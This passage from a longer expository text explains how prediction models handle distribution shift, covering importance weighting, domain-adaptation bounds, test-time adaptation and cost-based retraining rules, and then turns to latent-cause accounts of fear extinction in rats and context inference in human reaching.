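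Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recommend applying several diagnostics, updating the model and testing again. They also want an analysis to absorb errors in the parts not under study while staying sensitive to errors in the theory. In 2014 the BICEP2 team announced signs of gravitational waves from the early universe, but the signal later turned out to come from dust in our galaxy. The right correction was therefore a more flexible dust model. A learning rate cannot correct only the dust model, because it weakens the evidence about dust and gravitational waves by the same factor.

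## Income prediction moved between US states: distribution shift and retraining

A model can also start to predict badly when its user applies it in a new place. Suppose an economist fits a model to Californian census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and then uses it in Puerto Rico. The Puerto Rican data differ from the Californian data, so this is a case of distribution shift. The economist has to decide whether to keep the model, retune it or change its class.

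$X$ denotes the recorded facts about a person, such as age, education, occupation and hours worked, and $Y$ denotes the outcome. An input shift (also called covariate shift or covariate drift) changes how common each value of $X$ is. A relation shift, or target drift, changes how $Y$ is distributed among people with the same $X$. Knowing which shift occurred isn't enough to determine whether the model class is still adequate. After a relation shift, for instance, the model may need only new parameters, or it may need variables it never had.

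### Seven moves and their causes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built the WhyShift benchmark from five tabular datasets on income, house moves, health insurance, taxi rides and road accidents. They fitted 22 methods, each with 200 settings, to data from one place or period (the source) and measured accuracy on data from another (the target), testing more than 86,000 configurations in total.

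To find out why accuracy fell, they used a method called DISDE, from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). Let $P$ be the source and $Q$ the target, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's expected error on people with recorded facts $x$ in each. DISDE constructs a third distribution of inputs, $S$, concentrated on the kinds of people who are common in both places. The rise in error then splits into three parts:

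$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}$$

The middle part holds the inputs fixed and changes only the relation between inputs and outcomes. The other two parts make up the input shift. To approximate $S$, an analyst trains a classifier to predict which place a record came from, then gives more weight to records whose origin the classifier predicts with less certainty. The method needs labels (known outcomes) from both places.

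The table gives results for seven moves using XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. The last column shows how well a straight line predicts target accuracy from source accuracy across all configurations.

| Source and target | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed relation | $R^2$ of source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
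| House moves, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift by resampling Californians by age, because the natural shifts in their data came mostly from changes in the relation between inputs and outcome. When changes in the inputs account for most of the drop in accuracy, a model that does well on the population it was trained on usually does well on the new one. Accuracy on the training population is a poor guide to which model to choose when the relation changes.

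In 87.2 per cent of the 169 source-target pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, a changed relation between inputs and outcome accounted for over half of the fall. (The paper's introduction gives the share "primarily attributed" to this change as 80 per cent.) The count excludes moves that did little harm, so it does not show how often an ordinary move changes the relation. The income task in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), a set of 15 prediction tasks, also moves between regions, but accuracy falls by only about 1.25 per cent. Many moves combine both kinds of shift, as *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) notes for income records from New York and South Dakota.

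### Training for robustness

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is one family of methods meant to keep models accurate under shifts nobody has seen yet. It minimises the worst average error over a set of distributions close to the training data, rather than the average error on the training data.

In WhyShift, DRO did well in three of the seven moves and poorly in the rest. Methods that rebalance groups in the training data, or that require similar treatment of different groups, did about as well as plain XGBoost. Tree ensembles such as XGBoost were competitive in the target in six of the seven moves, but they lost as much accuracy in the move as other methods, so their advantage probably came from fitting the source better. DRO and the tree ensembles both improved markedly when Liu and colleagues chose their settings using a small labelled sample from the target. Building a worst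 case around the source requires a guess about how the target will differ, and even a few target labels help inform that guess.

The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which covered eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods, broadly confirmed these results. Relation shifts were still the most common, and robust methods still did no better than ordinary ones. The revision also examined why distributionally robust optimization (DRO) fails, and found that the underlying model class and its settings affected performance more than the set of distributions DRO guards against.

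Distributions can also shift over time, as well as between places. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025), Cai and Ye reported that neural networks for tabular data often perform worse as trends and seasonal patterns change. They attributed part of this decline to how analysts split data into training and validation sets.

### The missing variable

Liu and colleagues then asked which people the Californian model got wrong in Puerto Rico. They fitted one model to each place, using the weights that approximate $S$, and trained a small decision tree to find where the two models' predictions differed. The disagreement was greatest for college-educated people in managerial, business, financial, legal and educational jobs. Such jobs often require good communication, and Puerto Ricans mostly speak Spanish, so the researchers added a census variable for English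 proficiency.

Adding the new variable reduced the fall in accuracy from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, according to the paper's captions. The accuracies plotted in the same charts give slightly smaller falls, from 81.4 to 71.8 per cent without the variable and from 81.5 to 79.7 per cent with it. The variable barely changed accuracy in California, so anyone testing only there would have seen little reason to collect it.

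Omitting a variable can make a relation appear to have changed, as omitting expected inflation did in the Phillips curve. Suppose that everywhere, among people with the same age, schooling and job, 60 per cent of fluent English speakers earn over $50,000 and 20 per cent of the others do. If 90 per cent of these people are fluent in California and 20 per cent in Puerto Rico, then 56 per cent of them earn over $50,000 in California and 28 per cent in Puerto Rico. In a model without the language variable, the relation between the inputs and income appears to differ between the two places. Adding the variable shows that only the share of fluent speakers differs, which is an input shift.

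The improvement in Puerto Rico does not prove that language caused the difference in incomes. Poor English is more common in Puerto Rico than in California, so the variable may partly stand in for other features of the island's economy. The variable also brought no significant gain when Liu and colleagues applied the Californian model to South Dakota.

A user who cannot identify the missing variable can still collect labels where they are most useful. The researchers raised accuracy more by adding 250 records from the part of the population where the two models disagreed than by adding 250 records drawn at random from all of Puerto Rico.

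### Why the model class decides whether an input shift matters

Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 that the effect of a pure input shift depends on the model class. According to the summary of his result in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023), ordinary maximum likelihood still leads to the best model if the class contains the true relationship between inputs and outputs. Otherwise, it finds the model in the class that is best for the old inputs but not necessarily for the new ones, as with the straight lines fitted to a parabola.

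Shimodaira's correction was importance weighting. The weight of each old record is the ratio of the new input density to the old one, and the learner minimises the weighted error:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}, \qquad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Averaging over the old inputs with these weights gives the same result as averaging over the new ones, because $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ cancels. We therefore need only inputs from the new state. This equality holds only if the relation between inputs and income stays the same and there are old records wherever there are new inputs.

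The price is variance. If a few records have large weights, the estimate depends mostly on them. For a weighted average of outcomes with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance is $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, where the effective number of records is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In WhyShift's artificial age shift, about 80 per cent of the training records come from people under 25, and the target reverses the proportions. Matching the training data to the target therefore requires a weight of 1/4 for younger people and 4 for older people. With these weights, 1,000 records give only as much precision as 308 unweighted ones.

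A common compromise raises the weights to a power $s$ between 0 and 1. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, derive the resulting variance for linear regression, including a term for the model class's misfit, and show that the best power can lie strictly between 0 and 1. To see why, suppose a model predicts the same number for everybody, although the average outcome is $0.1\sigma$ higher for older people. The table shows the model's expected squared error in the target, excluding unavoidable noise, in thousandths of $\sigma^2$.

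| Method | Variance | Squared bias | Misfit of the class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average, no weights ($s = 0$) | 1.00 | 3.60 | 1.60 | 6.20 |
| One average, $s = 0.5$ | 1.56 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 4.06 |
| One average, full weights ($s = 1$) | 3.25 | 0 | 1.60 | 4.85 |
| Separate averages for the two ages | 4.25 | 0 | 0 | 4.25 |

The model in the bottom row belongs to a class that contains the truth. Weighting would not change this model, because each group's average stays the same whatever its weight. Half-strength weights in the wrong class still do slightly better, because the correct class estimates the older group's average from only 200 records. If the gap between the groups were $0.2\sigma$, the four totals would be 21.8, 11.6, 9.7 and 4.25, and revising the class would clearly be worthwhile.

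Zhang and colleagues propose averaging over several powers when the analyst does not know in advance how large such gaps are. The analyst can also divide the new density by a mixture of the old and new densities instead of by the old density alone. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, explain that these relative weights are more stable but introduce some bias. If the new density makes up a tenth of the mixture, no weight can exceed 10.

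In practice the density ratio is also unknown and must be estimated. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, note that these estimates usually converge more slowly than estimates of a fixed number of parameters, so error in the weights can account for most of the total error. Their method adds a flexible estimate of the average outcome at each input, and converges to the right answer if either this estimate or the estimated density ratio does.

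### Flexible models

Several recent results suggest that nonparametric models, which can become more detailed as data accumulate, can handle an input shift without weights. For example, the method of nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar old records, can learn at the best possible rate without them. However, Gogolashvili and colleagues point out that most of these results assume that the class contains the true relation, in which case weights are also unnecessary under Shimodaira's theory.

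They studied the missing case using kernel ridge regression, a method whose model classes range from straight lines to very flexible curves. With enough data, the method converges to the member of its class closest to the truth, where the measure of closeness depends on the weights. Even a flexible class can be misspecified, for instance if it contains only smooth curves and the true relation has a jump. A more flexible class usually comes closer to the truth everywhere, so the choice of weights matters less.

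A more flexible model of the recorded variables cannot make up for a variable that nobody recorded. In the invented example, a model trained on unlimited Californian records would still give 56 per cent. Importance weighting would not help either, because it only reweights outcomes from California.

### A bound with a term for the joint error

In 2010 Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer and colleagues published a bound on how badly a classifier can do after a move. Let $\varepsilon_P(h)$ and $\varepsilon_Q(h)$ be the error rates of a classifier $h$ in the source and the target, and let $H$ be the model class. Then

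$$\varepsilon_Q(h) \le \varepsilon_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2} d(P, Q) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in H}\big[\varepsilon_P(h') + \varepsilon_Q(h')\big]$$

The middle term compares the source and target inputs. Any two members of the class disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs. Half of $d$ is the largest difference between those two shares over all pairs of members, and an analyst can estimate it without labels. The last term, the joint error, is the lowest total error on source and target that any single member achieves.

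The proof compares $h$ with that best joint member, $h^*$. In the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. The rate at which they disagree is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ higher in the target than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

If $\lambda$ is large, no retuned model can do well in both places, because every member of the class has an error of at least $\lambda/2$ in one of them. Retuning may still work for the target alone. Comparing $\lambda$ with the sum of the lowest errors the class can reach in each place separately shows how much error comes from using one model for both. In the invented example, the best prediction without the language variable is "over $50,000" in California, with an error of 44 per cent, and "under" in Puerto Rico, with an error of 28 per cent.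 These add up to 0.72. The best single prediction for both is "under", with a joint error of 0.84, so sharing one model adds 0.12 to the total error. With the language variable, the joint error and the sum of the separate errors are both 0.62, so one model does as well as two separate ones.

A large joint error can also come from noise, which no model can remove, so it does not by itself show that the model class is wrong. Estimating the joint error also requires labels from the target, which users often lack at deployment.

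### What unlabelled data can reveal

Labels often arrive late. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, but it can test for an input shift immediately by training a classifier to tell old applications from new ones. If the classifier does better than chance on applications it has not seen, the inputs have changed. Whether the change is harmful depends on the model class and on the relation between inputs and labels.

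The applications do not include the outcomes. As *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, more unlabelled data give a more precise estimate of the distribution of inputs, but many relations between inputs and outcomes remain compatible with it. Guarantees become possible once the analyst assumes something that links the two states. The analyst could assume a pure input shift, or a pure label shift, in which outcomes become more or less common but people with a given outcome look the same as before. According to *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data, so the analyst can seldom confirm such an assumption.

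Methods that estimate lost accuracy without labels therefore rely on an assumption of this kind. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reweights the source records so that chosen statistics match those of the target, while changing the distribution as little as possible. It then estimates the model's expected error and identifies the variables responsible for the change. In tests, its estimates of target error were 30 to 70 per cent better than those of earlier methods, and it ran about ten times faster. Its explanations assume that the shift involves only a few variables and possibly the outcome, and the paper acknowledges that the problem has no definite answer if the target can differ arbitrarily.

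Test-time adaptation means adjusting a deployed model using the unlabelled data it receives. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, asked the narrower question of whether these data can show which adjustment is best. If they can, a user might not need to know the error of every possible adjustment.

They give an example in which unlabelled data cannot show whether to keep the old model or adapt it. Two worlds contain three kinds of input in the same proportions, 45, 25 and 30 per cent. In the first world, keeping the old model gives an error of 56 per cent and adapting it gives 25. In the second, keeping it gives 21 per cent and adapting it gives 53. The unlabelled data have the same distribution in both, so any rule that relies on them will choose wrongly at least half the time, averaged over the two worlds. However much unlabelled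 data the rule uses, its error will be on average at least 15 points higher than that of the better choice.

A few labels would usually be enough to tell the two worlds apart. The most common kind of input has a positive outcome 25 per cent of the time in the first world and 75 per cent in the second. A user who obtained nine labels for it and went with the majority would identify the right world about 95 per cent of the time.

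A poor summary of the data can create the same difficulty even when the full data would resolve it. Suppose a model scores people and predicts a high income for any score above 0. Scores average +2 for high earners and −2 for everyone else, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the two groups are equally common. In a new place, the average of all scores is 1 instead of 0. If everyone's score has risen by 1, moving the threshold to 1 cuts the error from 8.0 to 2.3 per cent. If scores within each group are unchanged but high earners now make up 75 per cent of the population, the same adjustment raises the error from 2.3 to 11.9 per cent. The two cases can be told apart by the shape of the score distribution, though not by its average.

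Even when the scores have shifted, the user has to estimate the shift from a finite batch. Jhawar and Wang prove that moving the threshold helps only if the shift exceeds a critical size. For large batches, this size is roughly $\sqrt{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}/\sqrt{n}$, where $\pm\mu$ are the group averages, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $n$ is the batch size. For the scores above, the critical size is 0.22 with a batch of 100.

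Their experiments used images and compared keeping a model with four published ways of adapting it. Presenting the same images in a correlated order instead of a random one changed the best action in 157 of 270 pairs on one benchmark and in 33 of 36 on another. In the 82 pairs on the first benchmark with the strongest reversals, existing selection rules that ignore order never changed their choice, while a rule that tracks how the model's outputs vary over time changed its choice in 92.7 per cent. This rule's advantage disappeared when the researchers varied the deployments at random, so tracking order is useful only where order affects which action is best. The unlabelled data in these experiments contained the information needed to choose an action, although the older rules ignored it. In the two-world example, only labels could help.

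### A cost rule for retraining

Once labels do arrive, retraining still costs money and staff time, and a new model can introduce new faults. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put these costs and the cost of mistakes in one formula. Suppose that in each of $T$ periods a user makes $N$ predictions, that every mistake costs $e$, and that retraining costs $c$. Let $\alpha = c/(eN)$ be the cost of retraining relative to getting every prediction in a period wrong. The total cost is then

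$$C = eN\left(\alpha \times \text{number of retrainings} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{error rate in period } t\right)$$

Retraining is worthwhile if the later fall in errors is worth more than $\alpha$. Let $L$ be the most that training data one period newer can change the error rate on any later data. Regol and colleagues prove that the best schedule includes at most $T - \sqrt{\alpha/L}$ retrainings, so it includes none if this bound is below 1.

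For example, suppose a lender makes 10,000 predictions a month and loses $10 on each mistake, and retraining costs $50,000, so that $\alpha$ is 0.5. If $L$ is half a percentage point and the lender plans for eight months, the formula gives −2, which rules out retraining. A model retrained in month $t$ is $t$ months newer than the original and serves for $9 - t$ months, so it saves at most $t(9-t)L$. The maximum is $20L$, or 0.1, which is worth $10,000, less than the cost of retraining.

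Future error rates are unknown, so Regol and colleagues forecast them from a handful of past models. A simple linear regression predicts a model's error from its training date, its age and how far the data have shifted. Their rule then compares the total cost of retraining now with that of waiting, using the 95th percentile of each to allow for bad luck.

They compared this rule with shift detectors, which retrain when a test signals a change, and with CARA, an earlier method from *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) that weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of keeping a stale model. The new rule had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA was slightly better on flight delays. On Australian electricity prices, a standard detector retrained once on average whether $\alpha$ was 0.1 or 0.9, because it ignores cost. The new rule retrained 2.5 times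 on average at the lower cost and 0.1 times at the higher one. The best schedule, chosen with perfect foresight, would have retrained 5.6 times at the lower cost and never at the higher one, so the rule was nearly ideal when retraining cost more but retrained too rarely when it cost less.

The formula does not require the new model to belong to the old class. In one of the tests, on photographs from wildlife cameras, each retraining could choose among 188 pretrained networks. A user can therefore treat retuning and class revision as separate actions, each with its own cost and its own forecast of errors. (For neural networks there are intermediate actions too, such as retraining only some layers.)

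### When new data cannot help

After a structural shift, retraining within the old class may not help. The user can check by setting aside some of the new labelled records, refitting a model of the old class to the rest, and comparing the original and refitted models on the records set aside. If both do equally badly, more records of the same kind will probably not help. An alarm based only on the error rate will still keep signalling a need to retrain, because the error stays high after every refit.

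The cause may be noise or missing structure. If a richer model class predicts the reserved records better, that is evidence of missing structure. If it does no better, the records may still lack a relevant variable, as the original income data lacked English proficiency.

New data also do not help when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes faster than labels arrive. If outcomes take a year to appear and the relation changes every six months, each retrained model fits a relation that no longer holds. If a lender works in California and Puerto Rico at the same time, retraining on the latest applications makes the model better for one place and worse for the other, so the lender needs two models or one that includes the missing variable.

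Whether to collect that variable again depends on cost. In WhyShift's figures, adding English proficiency cut the Californian model's error rate in Puerto Rico from 28.2 to 20.3 per cent, or 7.9 fewer mistakes per 100 people. If each mistake costs the lender $10, asking about English proficiency is worth at most 79 cents a person, and less if retraining on Puerto Rican records could give part of the same gain.

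## Fear extinction and reaching: when animals and people start a new model

A lender who retrains an income model on Puerto Rican records can keep a copy of the Californian one. Some animals also seem to keep an old model when they learn a new one. A rat that has heard a tone just before a foot shock several times will freeze when it hears the tone again. If the experimenter then plays the tone many times without shocks, a procedure called extinction, the freezing fades. But it often comes back after a few weeks (spontaneous recovery), after a shock without the tone (reinstatement), or when the rat hears the tone outside the place where extinction happened (renewal).

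The standard mathematical account of conditioning, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, treats all of this as retuning. Each trial changes the strength of an association by a fraction of the prediction error. If the tone is the only cue with an association, extinction undoes what conditioning built up, leaving no fear to return.

### A prior that leaves room for a new cause

Gershman, Blei and Niv, in *Context, Learning, and Extinction* (2010), proposed that the animal sorts its experiences by hidden cause. It assumes that one unobserved cause produces everything it notices on a trial, and that it doesn't know how many causes exist. After $t$ trials, of which $N_k$ came from cause $k$, the prior probabilities for the next trial are

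$$P(\text{old cause } k) = \frac{N_k}{t+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{a new cause}) = \frac{\alpha}{t+\alpha}$$

Statisticians call this prior the Chinese restaurant process, after customers who usually join a table with probability proportional to the number of people already sitting there, but occasionally start a new one. Causes that have been active often are more probable under this prior, but a new cause is always possible. A larger $\alpha$ makes new causes more likely.

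The likelihood measures how well each cause explains the trial. Each cause has its own probabilities for shock, tone and box. Before any data, all values of these probabilities are equally plausible, so the estimated probability of an outcome is the number of times the cause has produced it plus one, divided by the number of trials assigned to the cause plus the number of possible outcomes.

Suppose a rat has had 20 tone-shock trials in box A, attributes them all to one cause, and now hears the tone without a shock. There are three possible boxes, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, as in most of the 2010 simulations.

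| | Old cause | New cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Probability of no shock | 1/22 | 1/2 |
| Probability of the tone | 21/22 | 1/2 |
| Probability of the box, if it is A | 21/23 | 1/3 |
| Probability of the box, if it is B | 1/23 | 1/3 |
| Posterior in box A | 99% | 1% |
| Posterior in box B | 82% | 18% |

In box A, the rat almost certainly updates the old cause, and its estimate of the chance of a shock falls from 95 to 91 per cent. In box B, a new cause is already a serious possibility. If there are still no shocks, a single new cause becomes a more probable explanation of all the trials in box B than the old cause, by about 4 to 1 after five trials and 260 to 1 after ten. The rat's estimate of the chance of a shock under the old cause then stays at 95 per cent.

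Attributing the absence of shocks to a new cause produces renewal, the return of fear outside the box where it was extinguished. After 50 trials without shock in box B, a rat that makes this attribution should expect a shock with a probability of about 4 per cent in box B, 91 per cent in box A, where it was first shocked, and 46 per cent in a third box. In a 1979 experiment by Mark Bouton and Robert Bolles, rats' fear likewise returned in the original box and in an unfamiliar one, but not in the extinction box.

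All the causes have the same form, so each new cause is another model of the same kind with its own parameters. A change-point method like the one used on the Nile also starts over with new parameters, but a rat that infers hidden causes can go back to the old parameters.

The model can also explain why rats younger than about 22 days don't show renewal. Gershman and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero for young rats, which forces every trial into one cause. Rats that are conditioned before that age but undergo extinction after it do show renewal, as the model predicts. Gershman and colleagues explained the effects of damage to the hippocampus in the same way, but the evidence is mixed. One study found that such damage impaired renewal, while two earlier studies that used other kinds of lesion found renewal intact.

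### Making the shocks gradually rarer

If a large surprise makes a rat infer a new cause, a series of small surprises might change the old memory instead. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013) tested this idea. All the rats had three tone-shock pairings and, a day later, heard 24 more tones in the same box. The standard group received no more shocks. The gradual group received shocks on tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the shocks became rarer. The reverse group also received five shocks, but on tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so they became more frequent. No group received shocks on the last nine tones.

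In the first experiment, the test came 30 days after extinction. In the second, the rats received two shocks without a tone the day after extinction, and the test came a day later. The table shows the percentage of each tone's duration that the rats spent frozen.

| Test | Group | Rats | End of extinction | At test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 30 days | Standard | 16 | 24 | 28 | +4 |
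| | Gradual | 16 | 30 | 22 | −8 |
| | Reverse | 15 | 27 | 34 | +7 |
| After two shocks | Standard | 8 | 13 | 54 | +41 |
| | Gradual | 12 | 26 | 32 | +6 |
| | Reverse | 12 | 23 | 56 | +33 |

The result is clearer in the second experiment, where the gradual group froze much less at the test, even though it had frozen somewhat more than the other groups at the end of extinction. In the first experiment, fear hardly returned in the standard group either, so gradual extinction had little to prevent.

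The first experiment also tested freezing one day after extinction. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Corrigendum*, corrected an error in the analysis of this test. Freezing had risen overnight in the gradual and reverse groups but not in the standard group. The result at 30 days still held, but the gradual group's rise in fear after a day, followed by low fear after a month, does not look like the effect of simply overwriting the fear memory.

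The 2010 model can't explain these results. All the phases took place in one box, and with the settings above the model infers a single cause even when the shocks stop abruptly. Its exact posterior also depends on which trials occurred and not on when, so the gradual and reverse groups, which had the same trials in a different order, should end up with the same expectations. Gershman and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that a successful account would need to include how the frequency of shocks changes over time. *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017) presents a version of the theory with a prior that favours recently active causes, and *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2022) revisits the problem.

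### Repeating the test in rats and people

Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, weakened the shocks instead of making them rarer. After conditioning at 0.8 milliamps, rats in the gradual groups received shocks of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 milliamps on successive days, and then none. Across six experiments, the 46 rats in these groups showed about 0.9 standard deviations less spontaneous recovery than the 47 rats that had standard extinction. The groups in each experiment had only eight rats, and several individual comparisons were not significant.

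Two control groups showed that the benefit depended on a gradual decrease, and not just on exposure to weak shocks. Rats that had the same weak shocks in a scrambled order were as fearful after a reminder shock as rats that had standard extinction. In rats that went straight from 0.8 to 0.1 milliamps, fear returned with time, as it did in the standard group.

When the weakening shocks came in a different box from conditioning, or three weeks after it, the benefit reversed, and rats showed more recovery of fear after gradual extinction than after standard extinction. Kennedy and colleagues had simulated a latent-state model by Cochran and Cisler in which only errors in predicting the shock can start a new state, and it predicted no reversal. The 2010 model fits the change of box better because it treats the box as a feature of each trial, so a new box makes a new cause more likely.

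The human evidence is weaker. Shiban, Wittmann and colleagues (2015), in *Gradual extinction reduces reinstatement*, tested 31 people and found that making an unpleasant air blast gradually rarer reduced the return of fear in the startle reflex but not in skin conductance or in people's ratings of the danger. Wang, Luck and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of gradual extinction training on the renewal of electrodermal conditional responses*, point out that the groups' startle responses in that study already differed at the end of extinction. They tried the exact shock schedules from the rat study on 108 people, but fear did not extinguish in the gradual or the reverse group, so the experiment could not test whether it returned. Fear may have persisted because participants noticed the pattern of shocks.

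In the largest human studies, occasional shocks during extinction did not reduce relapse. Quintero, Flores and colleagues (2022) reported these three experiments, with 107, 157 and 75 participants, in *Limitations of occasional reinforced extinction to alleviate spontaneous recovery and reinstatement effects*. They measured only how strongly people expected a shock, which may depend more on conscious reasoning than a startle reflex does. Differences in method make it hard to say why the studies disagree. Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, found 242 studies but no common procedure, and judged them too varied for a meta-analysis.

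### Returning fear without a second memory

Fear can also return in a learner that only retunes, if its model includes the surroundings. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, predict the shock by adding up the weights of all the cues present, and never let the prediction fall below zero. Suppose the tone has a weight of 1 and a new box has a weight of 0. Each time the tone plays in the box without a shock, both weights fall by the same amount, so the prediction reaches zero when the tone's weight is 0.5 and the box's is −0.5. Learning then stops, because the box has become a safety signal that cancels the tone's remaining weight. If the tone then plays in a neutral box, the prediction rises back to 0.5.

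To explain spontaneous recovery, Paskewitz and colleagues let negative weights decay with time, so the box suppresses the rat's fear less and less. Return of fear is therefore not enough to show that the rat formed a second memory. Like the simple Phillips curve, the first model lacked a variable, and adding it makes the old association look much more stable.

Bouton and colleagues offered another explanation in 2004, which Quintero and colleagues favour for their results. During conditioning, an animal learns that one shock trial follows another. If it receives occasional shocks during extinction, it learns that a shock can also precede a safe trial. A later shock then causes less alarm, even though the original fear memory is unchanged. This explains why a few shocks during extinction can slow relearning, but it does not by itself explain lower fear after a month without shocks.

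### How slow change can go unnoticed

A simple learner shows why the speed of a change could matter. Suppose it corrects half of each prediction error and starts a new model only when an error exceeds 3. If the quantity it predicts rises by 1 on every trial, the error settles at 2, so the learner keeps adjusting its old model even after the quantity has risen by 100. A sudden jump of 10 makes it start a new model immediately. If the quantity later returns to its old value, the learner that saw the jump can reuse its old model, while the one that saw the gradual rise has overwritten it.

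The rate of change is therefore a poor guide to whether the world has one regime or two. A law with a fixed set of parameters whose values drift slowly can look the same to this learner as a gradual switch between two recurring regimes. For an animal, keeping the old fear is useful if the shocks may return and harmful if they never will.

A learner with a full record could compare the first trial with the last and notice the difference, but keeping a full record takes a lot of memory. *Episodic memory for continual model learning* (Nagy and Orban, 2017) simulated a learner that keeps only a summary for its current best model. The learner had to decide how many clusters had produced 12 data points. One odd point rarely justifies another cluster, so the learner folds it into the summary and discards it. When the next odd point arrives, the evidence from the first is gone. Storing just one or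 two surprising points substantially improved the chance of finding the right number of clusters. When there were three clusters, it doubled the chance of correctly switching from two to three.

Storing surprising observations would probably help little with slow drift, since no single observation is surprising. An ordinary old observation would be more useful, because the current model would predict it badly.

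### Separate memories for reaching

In 2021 James Heald, Máté Lengyel and Daniel Wolpert applied similar ideas to human movement in their COIN model, short for contextual inference. People in their experiments reached for targets while holding a robotic handle that pushed the hand sideways, and with practice they learned to push back. On some trials the robot held the hand on a straight path, so the researchers could measure how hard people pushed against the force they expected, even though it was absent.

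In the COIN model, the learner keeps a separate estimate of the push, $x_k$, for each context $k$. The prior is a relative of the Chinese restaurant process that also learns which contexts tend to persist or follow one another. The learner's response is an average of the estimates, weighted by the probability $p_k$ of each context:

$$\text{response} = \sum_k p_k\, x_k$$

The response can therefore change because the memories change or because the probabilities used to weight them change. Heald and colleagues call the first proper learning and the second apparent learning. Suppose one memory specifies a force of +1 and another a force of −1. With probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, the response is +0.8. If the probabilities move to 50 and 50 per cent, the response falls to zero, although neither memory has changed. A researcher who records only the response can easily mistake apparent learning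 for forgetting.

Their first test used spontaneous recovery. People trained for a long time with a push in one direction, then briefly with the opposite push, until their responses returned to near the starting level. When the robot held their hands on the straight path, they began to compensate for the first push again. But this recovery does not require separate contexts. In 2006 Maurice Smith, Ali Ghazizadeh and Reza Shadmehr explained it with a quick process and a slow process whose outputs add together. The quick process learns the second push and soon forgets it, so the slow process's memory of the first push becomes visible.

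To distinguish between the explanations, Heald and colleagues inserted two trials with the original push into the final phase. People's compensation returned strongly and lasted. The COIN model predicts this, because two trials are enough to convince a learner that the first context is back. The two-speed model predicts a weaker response that fades sooner.

In another experiment, people learned two opposite pushes, each with its own visual cue, and researchers then measured how much a single trial changed a memory. Both the cue and the push affected the size of the change, as expected if the learner updates each memory in proportion to the probability that its context was active. A learner that assigned each trial wholly to one context would update only that context's memory.

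Gradual change also affects how people learn movements. Florian Kagerer and colleagues reported in 1997 that people adapted more fully to a rotated view of their hand's movement when the rotation increased in small steps than when it appeared all at once. After the gradual rotation ended, they also made larger errors in the opposite direction. This would make sense if they had changed their ordinary memory of how to move instead of forming a new one, though people are also less likely to adopt a conscious strategy when they don't notice a change.

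Work by Guy Avraham and colleagues limits how much contextual inference can explain. In 2021 they found that people relearned a perturbation faster when they could use conscious strategies, but that their unconscious adaptation was weaker the second time. Heald and colleagues had attributed faster relearning to contextual inference, so that account may not hold for every part of the motor system. In 2022 Avraham's group showed that tones and lights can come to shift people's reaches in ways that follow the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which is further evidence that some effects of context need only associations with cues.

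### A threshold for creating a strategy

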